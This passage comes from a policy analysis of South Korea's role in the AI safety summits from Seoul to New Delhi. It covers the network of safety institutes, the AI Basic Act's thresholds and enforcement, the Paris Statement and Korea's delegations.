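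The Seoul texts set out the ambition to form a network, but the US government did much of the organising. Ramage reported that the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the San Francisco meeting on the first day of the Seoul summit. Korea contributed by co-hosting the summit and joining the network as a founding member. Kim also said that Korea had promised to sign cooperation agreements with five of the other members.

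The network's joint tests are the best evidence that institutes carried out paragraph 1.6. According to the Korean institute's slides, they began by testing Meta's Llama 3.1 on tasks that included school mathematics and reading comprehension. The testers found that they could work across languages but needed to align their methods. They then tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, on cybersecurity and other topics, and had problems with imperfect translations, subjective grading and the limits of automatic scoring. The slides list the United States, Britain, Singapore and Japan as leaders of the exercises but do not describe Korea's part.

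Korea's AI Safety Institute kept its evaluations of models private until June 2026, when it decided to publish them gradually, according to *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026). The science ministry told Money Today that the institute had tested 42 Korean and foreign models by August, none of them before release (*Can't verify safety before launch?*, 2026). The newspaper added that Korea had no legal or institutional channel for companies to submit unreleased models.

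The ministry replied that public bodies in other countries rarely publish evaluations of commercial models, and pointed to its published results for Kanana. This is a reasonable defence of the institute's openness, but it does not address timing. If testers find a serious danger only after release, people may already be using the model. Britain's institute, by contrast, tested an OpenAI model before release on a simulated company network, where the model completed a 32-stage attack in two of ten attempts. Money Today's comparison with the United States was less fair. It wrote that companies there "must" undergo pre-release tests. Five companies were already taking part in such evaluations, but the White House was still discussing a plan for access of up to 30 days.

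The institute has also done some of the work on shared science that leaders described in the Statement of Intent. According to KDI, Kim announced that it was preparing a Korean edition of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. *김명주 AI안전연구소장* (김, 2026) reported that in November 2026, shortly before the institute's second anniversary, Kim was still its director and argued that people needed somewhere to take new problems with AI.

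### The AI Basic Act

Ministers also recognised in 1.2 that governments have a role in establishing frameworks to manage the risks of frontier AI. Korea's main framework is the AI Basic Act, which combines support for the industry with a limited set of duties for companies. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024 (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2024). The government enacted it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026 (CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025).

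The summit probably did not cause the law. Civil society groups were already criticising an AI bill before the leaders met. The final Act merged 19 bills, five from the ruling party, 12 from the opposition and two from both, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). The summit may still have influenced the safety rules. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, said the government was starting from "the most basic level of global consensus" (Jie, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, 2026). He may have meant the Seoul texts, the EU's AI law, or both.

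Article 12 of the Act covers the AI Safety Institute, which had opened a month before the Assembly voted. Article 32, which contains the duty closest to the Seoul texts, requires companies with the largest AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to set up a way to manage safety incidents. They must also send the results to the minister, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). Draft rules from September 2025 would have given companies three months to report after confirmation that the duty applied to them, and seven days after a serious incident, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

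The threshold is 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the total number of arithmetic steps a developer uses in training. A system must also use state-of-the-art technology and be capable of a broad impact on fundamental rights, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. A company can count computation before anyone has tested the model, but the count does not show whether the model can help someone make a weapon. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that computation is "not a reliable predictor of risk" and that the threshold should be dropped. It recommends that the institute instead test systems already in use and publish the findings.

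When the Act took effect, the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria for its legal duty on frontier safety. The duty therefore applied to no company, at least until developers released larger models. Korean officials called the duty a world first. It was at most the first in an individual country, because the European Union had applied its rules on general-purpose AI since August 2025.

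Enforcement is light as well. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year without investigations or fines, though the International Trade Administration reports an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. After that, the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and Jie reports that companies would pay it only if they ignored an order to correct a problem. Seungmin Helen Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, compares this with a maximum of €35 million under the EU law and doubts that the Korean fine would matter to most medium-sized or large companies. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean start-ups, 98 per cent said that they were not ready to comply.

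The government was revising the law by late 2026. Amendments that took effect in July dealt with public purchasing of AI and help for people who have difficulty using it (Edaily, *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). In September, a working group began drafting further changes and looking at AI agents and robots (이, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*, 2026).

On 6 November, the national AI strategy committee decided to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except on defence and security, which the Act does not cover. Ha Jung-woo, who had gone to Bletchley for Naver, chaired the meeting (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*). Ten days later, critics complained that it was still unclear which companies had which duties, and that victims lacked a proper route to compensation when an AI agent caused harm (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*). The grace period cannot end before January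 2027, and officials have left open the possibility of extending it.

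## Paris, February 2025: a minister-led delegation and a broader statement

France called the third summit the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron chaired it with Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Britain had capped the Bletchley summit at 100 people from 30 countries. France hosted more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Macron wanted them to discuss opportunity and investment more than risk.

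Yoo Sang-im, who succeeded Lee Jong-ho as Minister of Science and ICT, led the Korean delegation. Ko Hak-soo, who chaired the Personal Information Protection Commission, Korea's privacy regulator, also went. The Korea Times' *Samsung, Naver executives to attend AI Action Summit in Paris next week* listed Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, and Samsung's Cheun Kyung-whoon, who had been at Bletchley, as the expected company guests. The organisers had also invited Bae Kyung-hoon, the president of LG AI Research.

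President Yoon had spoken to the other leaders at both earlier summits, but by February 2025 he could not act as president. He had declared martial law in early December, and lawmakers voted it down within hours. The National Assembly impeached him on 14 December, which suspended his powers. It then impeached the acting president, Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, on 27 December (International IDEA, 2024). Finance Minister Choi Sang-mok then served as acting president until 24 March. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April.

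Korea had an acting head of state during the summit, so Choi could in principle have gone. The press reports on the delegation do not explain why he didn't. The most likely reason is that he was also acting prime minister and finance minister during a constitutional crisis.

### Yoo on electricity and chips

Yoo spoke on 10 February in a session on making AI competitive and sustainable worldwide. He said that AI systems already used about as much power as a country, and that some studies suggested their consumption could rise up to tenfold. The Asia Business Daily's *Power Consumption May Increase Up to 10 Times with AI* does not name the country or the studies. The comparison is hard to use without knowing the country, because some countries consume hundreds of times as much electricity as others.

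His solution was low-power AI chips. Korea was developing them, along with supporting hardware and software, and the government wanted to install such chips in a planned National AI Computing Center. This was the third summit in a row at which a Korean minister had promoted them. Lee had done so in 2023 after other governments asked Korea, as the next host, to suggest more agenda items, according to The Asia Business Daily.

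The newspaper explained Yoo's choice of subject by the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century British economist who found that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption. But the paradox is also an objection to Yoo's solution, more efficient chips. In the same session Lisa Su, head of the American chip company AMD, announced plans to make its AI products 30 times as efficient within five years. If people then ran 300 times as much computation, AI would use ten times as much electricity as before. Cheaper computation makes such growth more likely. Better chips are still worth having, but they can't guarantee lower consumption, and the reports of Yoo's speech mention no other measure to limit it.

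Other speakers partly supported him. Kim Sang-hyup, head of the Global Green Growth Institute, an intergovernmental body in Seoul, forecast that data centres would account for half the growth in American power demand by 2026. Aiman Ezzat of the consulting firm Capgemini described an AI system that had cut power use at a site in India by 29 per cent.

Yoo also presented the AI Basic Act, which the government had enacted three weeks earlier, and Korea's plans for AI education and digital inclusion. He met Lynn Parker, a White House science official, to review cooperation and compare AI policies. He also met the European Commission's vice-president for technology and Singapore's digital minister. The Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue* lists joint technology development, mutual recognition of standards and the EU's Horizon Europe research programme among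 the subjects discussed. As after Bletchley, the ministry reported no new agreement from these meetings.

### Ko and the privacy regulators

On 11 February, Ko's commission held a roundtable with the OECD and its French counterpart, the CNIL. There the privacy regulators of Korea, France, Britain, Ireland and Australia signed a joint statement on AI and personal data.

Developers train AI models on huge amounts of data, and privacy law usually requires a legal ground for using any of it that is personal. Regulators in different countries may disagree about which grounds are valid. In CNIL's *Joint statement on building trustworthy data governance frameworks* (2025), the five regulators mention consent, contractual necessity and legitimate interest. They commit to developing a shared understanding of when each applies, exchanging information on proportionate safety measures and monitoring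 AI's effects on society. They also promise to work more closely with competition and consumer authorities and to reduce legal uncertainty, for instance through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

"Commit" is firmer than the verbs governments used for most of their safety plans in Seoul, but the regulators set no deadlines and did not settle which grounds were lawful. The Asia Business Daily's *Five Countries Including Korea, England, and France Take Steps* presented the statement as a move towards international privacy standards, though it was at most an early one.

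Participants at the roundtable agreed that uncertainty held back innovation more than regulation did. Ko said it was urgent to make different countries' privacy rules work together, because AI agents and AI that runs on people's own devices were adding to the uncertainty. This complaint was more precise than Lee's warnings at Bletchley about regulation slowing the industry, because it distinguished unclear rules from strict but clear ones, which a company can adapt to.

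Ko also thought the summit had moved on from what the journalist Choonsik Yoo (2025), in *Focus of AI discussion shifting away from extreme-risk warnings*, called warnings about "mostly unconfirmed risks or extreme scenarios". He thought this was because more people were familiar with AI services. His description fits the official programme, but using a chatbot every day tells people little about whether a more capable model could help someone make a weapon. The first full International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, came out a week before the summit, and CSIS found that several side events in Paris dealt with loss of human control over AI.

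The privacy statement has outlasted many summit texts. Twenty regulators had signed it by September 2025, when Ko's commission hosted their annual assembly in Seoul, according to CNIL's *Joint Statement on Trustworthy Data Governance for AI* (2025). The commission scheduled a follow-up symposium for 25 June 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 privacy regulators (PIPC, 2026).

### The Paris Statement

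Korea also joined the main government statement, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). News reports often said that 60 or 61 countries had joined. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The French presidency's press version of 11 February lists Estonia twice, leaves out Cambodia and adds organisations such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face.

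The Statement is short and covers only civilian AI. Governments set six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without concentrated markets, good effects on work, sustainability, and international cooperation. They also describe three practical projects: a platform to support AI in the public interest, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs.

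The statement covers safety in one brief paragraph near the end. The governments "commend the role" of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They also promise to keep addressing AI's risks to reliable information and to continue work on transparency.

| Subject | Seoul texts, May 2024 | Paris Statement, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for severe risk | Ministers planned to develop proposals before Paris | Absent |
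| Weapons and loss of human oversight | Ministers described both as possible severe risks | Absent |
| AI safety institutes | Leaders supported them and planned a network | Absent |
| Energy | Ministers encouraged low-power chips, efficient models and cleaner data centres | An observatory, and more investment in sustainable AI |
| Who joined | Ten countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |

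The missing thresholds matter most because the ministers had set Paris as their deadline for them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had counted joint work on thresholds among the Seoul summit's achievements. It later urged countries not to join the Paris Statement, which it considered vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity".

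The companies kept their promises better than the governments did. CSIS reported that many of the companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul had kept them by the Paris summit, but none presented its framework there.

Governments also wrote that they had discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time and in a multi-stakeholder format". Korea had reason to object, since the ministers' statement in Seoul had already covered the subject. The claim is accurate only if it refers to the first discussion that included companies and civil society as well as governments. Yoo's government still joined the Paris statement, though it received no credit there for a subject it had promoted for more than a year.

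In the Seoul Declaration, reproduced by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), the leaders had already used the title "AI Action Summit" and described the summits as a forum for governance that promotes safety, innovation and inclusivity. Korea had helped to widen the subject, and France widened it much further. The size of the meeting also contributed to the broader statement, since agreement is harder to reach among 58 countries than among ten.

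The United States and Britain did not join the declaration, for different reasons. A British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security. According to CSIS, the United States reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. The Asia Business Daily reported that both countries stayed out because they saw the declaration as regulatory, which doesn't match Britain's explanation. China joined, although it had not joined the ministers' statement in Seoul.

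Korea joined the Paris statement, unlike the United States and Britain, its co-host nine months earlier. Every other government that had joined the Seoul Declaration also joined in Paris, as did 21 of the 27 countries in the Seoul ministerial statement. Korea was already doing almost everything the statement called for, and staying out would have been more conspicuous than joining. Reports of the trip do not give the Korean government's reasons.

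South Korea appears to have played a small part in the summit's practical projects. A footnote in the Statement's French version names nine founders of the public-interest AI platform: Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India. The Statement names no members for the energy observatory or the jobs network. France also launched a Coalition for Sustainable AI, and Kim Sang-hyup's institute, GGGI (2025), announced that it had joined. The institute has 49 member states, so its decision does not show that the Korean government also joined.

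### The bid to lead the network

On 4 February, Minister Yoo said that Korea would use the Paris summit to propose taking over leadership of the ten-member network of AI safety institutes, which was then less than three months old. *South Korea seeks to lead global AI safety institute network, minister says* (Choonsik Yoo, 2025) reported the plan as part of an effort to give Korea a larger role in AI governance.

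There is no public evidence that Yoo formally made the proposal. The Asia Business Daily's report on his meetings, which draws on the ministry's announcement, does not mention the network. The Korea AI Safety Institute's slides list the leadership as undecided from after the Paris summit until July. Korea may have asked and been refused, or dropped the idea when it saw that the Americans and the British were changing their approach. Donald Trump's administration had taken office in January, and Britain renamed its own body the AI Security Institute within days of the summit.

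The technical work continued without a settled chair. The slides schedule a third joint test for April to July, with cybersecurity and AI agents among the possible topics. In July 2025 the members met in Canada. Kim Myuhng-joo, the Korean institute's director, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep working together despite their governments' differences, and that Britain would take over from the United States after November. Choonsik Yoo (2025) reported in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* that they had also discussed a new name, but some members opposed it.

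The opposition did not last, and after a meeting in San Diego that December the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the members' "evolving priorities". The name fits what the members had mostly done together, which was to work out how to test models. It also made membership easier for governments that no longer wanted to talk about safety, which was probably part of its appeal.

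Britain was the obvious candidate to coordinate because its institute was the oldest and by far the largest. The gap has remained wide. Figures that the lawmaker 이정헌 (Lee Jeong-heon) obtained in September 2026 show that the Korean institute had six technical evaluators and five servers with graphics processors for running AI models. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget for the year of about 121.6 billion won, nearly 14 times Korea's 8.9 billion. Lee wants to amend the AI Basic Act to give the Korean institute legal independence and control over its own staff and budget, which it lacks as a part of ETRI.

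The network met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference. Its San Diego meeting had also been held beside such a conference, so the choice of Seoul was less of a diplomatic success than it may sound. By then the members had finished their first best-practice guidance, which advises outside evaluators on how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, bring out a model's full abilities and keep results comparable. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also lists three new articles by member institutes from Singapore, Canada and France, but none from South Korea.

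Kim has since suggested that Korea volunteer for a different role, inspecting the most advanced American and Chinese models. The two countries are unlikely to let each other do this, so a third country might one day have to. In August 2026 he told the British coordinators that Korea would take an active part in any evaluation system that the institutes ran jointly. He called the third-country role a hope for now, and said that Korea would first need frontier technology and better testing skills, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*. His assessment is fair, because an institute with six evaluators would struggle to test one leading model thoroughly, and both powers would have to trust its findings.

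### From company guests to government

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. By then Lee Jae-myung was Korea's president, having won the election held after Yoon's removal. Korea's chief delegate was Bae Kyung-hoon, deputy prime minister and Minister of Science and ICT, who had been invited to Paris a year earlier as the head of LG's AI laboratory.

Before leaving, Bae said the summit would help Korea "move beyond its role as a simple technology powerhouse" and lead in AI governance, as The Korea Times (2026) reported. On 19 February he told the other chief delegates about Korea's digital infrastructure and its experience with the AI Basic Act, which had taken effect four weeks earlier. He also met with Anthropic to discuss AI's effects on industry and cooperation on safety, according to DigitalToday (2026).

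The next day he and Singapore's Josephine Teo chaired the council of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works through the OECD. Korea did have a leading role here, though in a body that mostly produces research and policy tools. The members' priorities in the co-chairs' summary (GPAI, 2026) include better data on computing capacity, analysis of AI agents and easier reporting under the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. Bae also met Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to discuss carrying out a technology agreement the two countries had concluded in 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon Chairs GPAI Ministerial Council Meeting in India* (2026) gives no details of what they decided.

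Korea endorsed the New Delhi declaration along with 89 other countries, this time including the United States and Britain. The text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), describes most of its initiatives as voluntary and often only "takes note" of them. It covers energy-efficient AI, which Korea had raised before, but does not contain the word "safety".

Ha Jung-woo, who had attended Bletchley for Naver, also moved from industry to government. President Lee appointed him senior presidential secretary for AI in June 2025, and he later chaired the national AI strategy committee's meeting on amending the AI Basic Act. He and Bae know the technology far better than most politicians. But Naver and LG AI Research had both signed pledges in Seoul, and the two men now help decide how strictly the government treats companies like their former employers.
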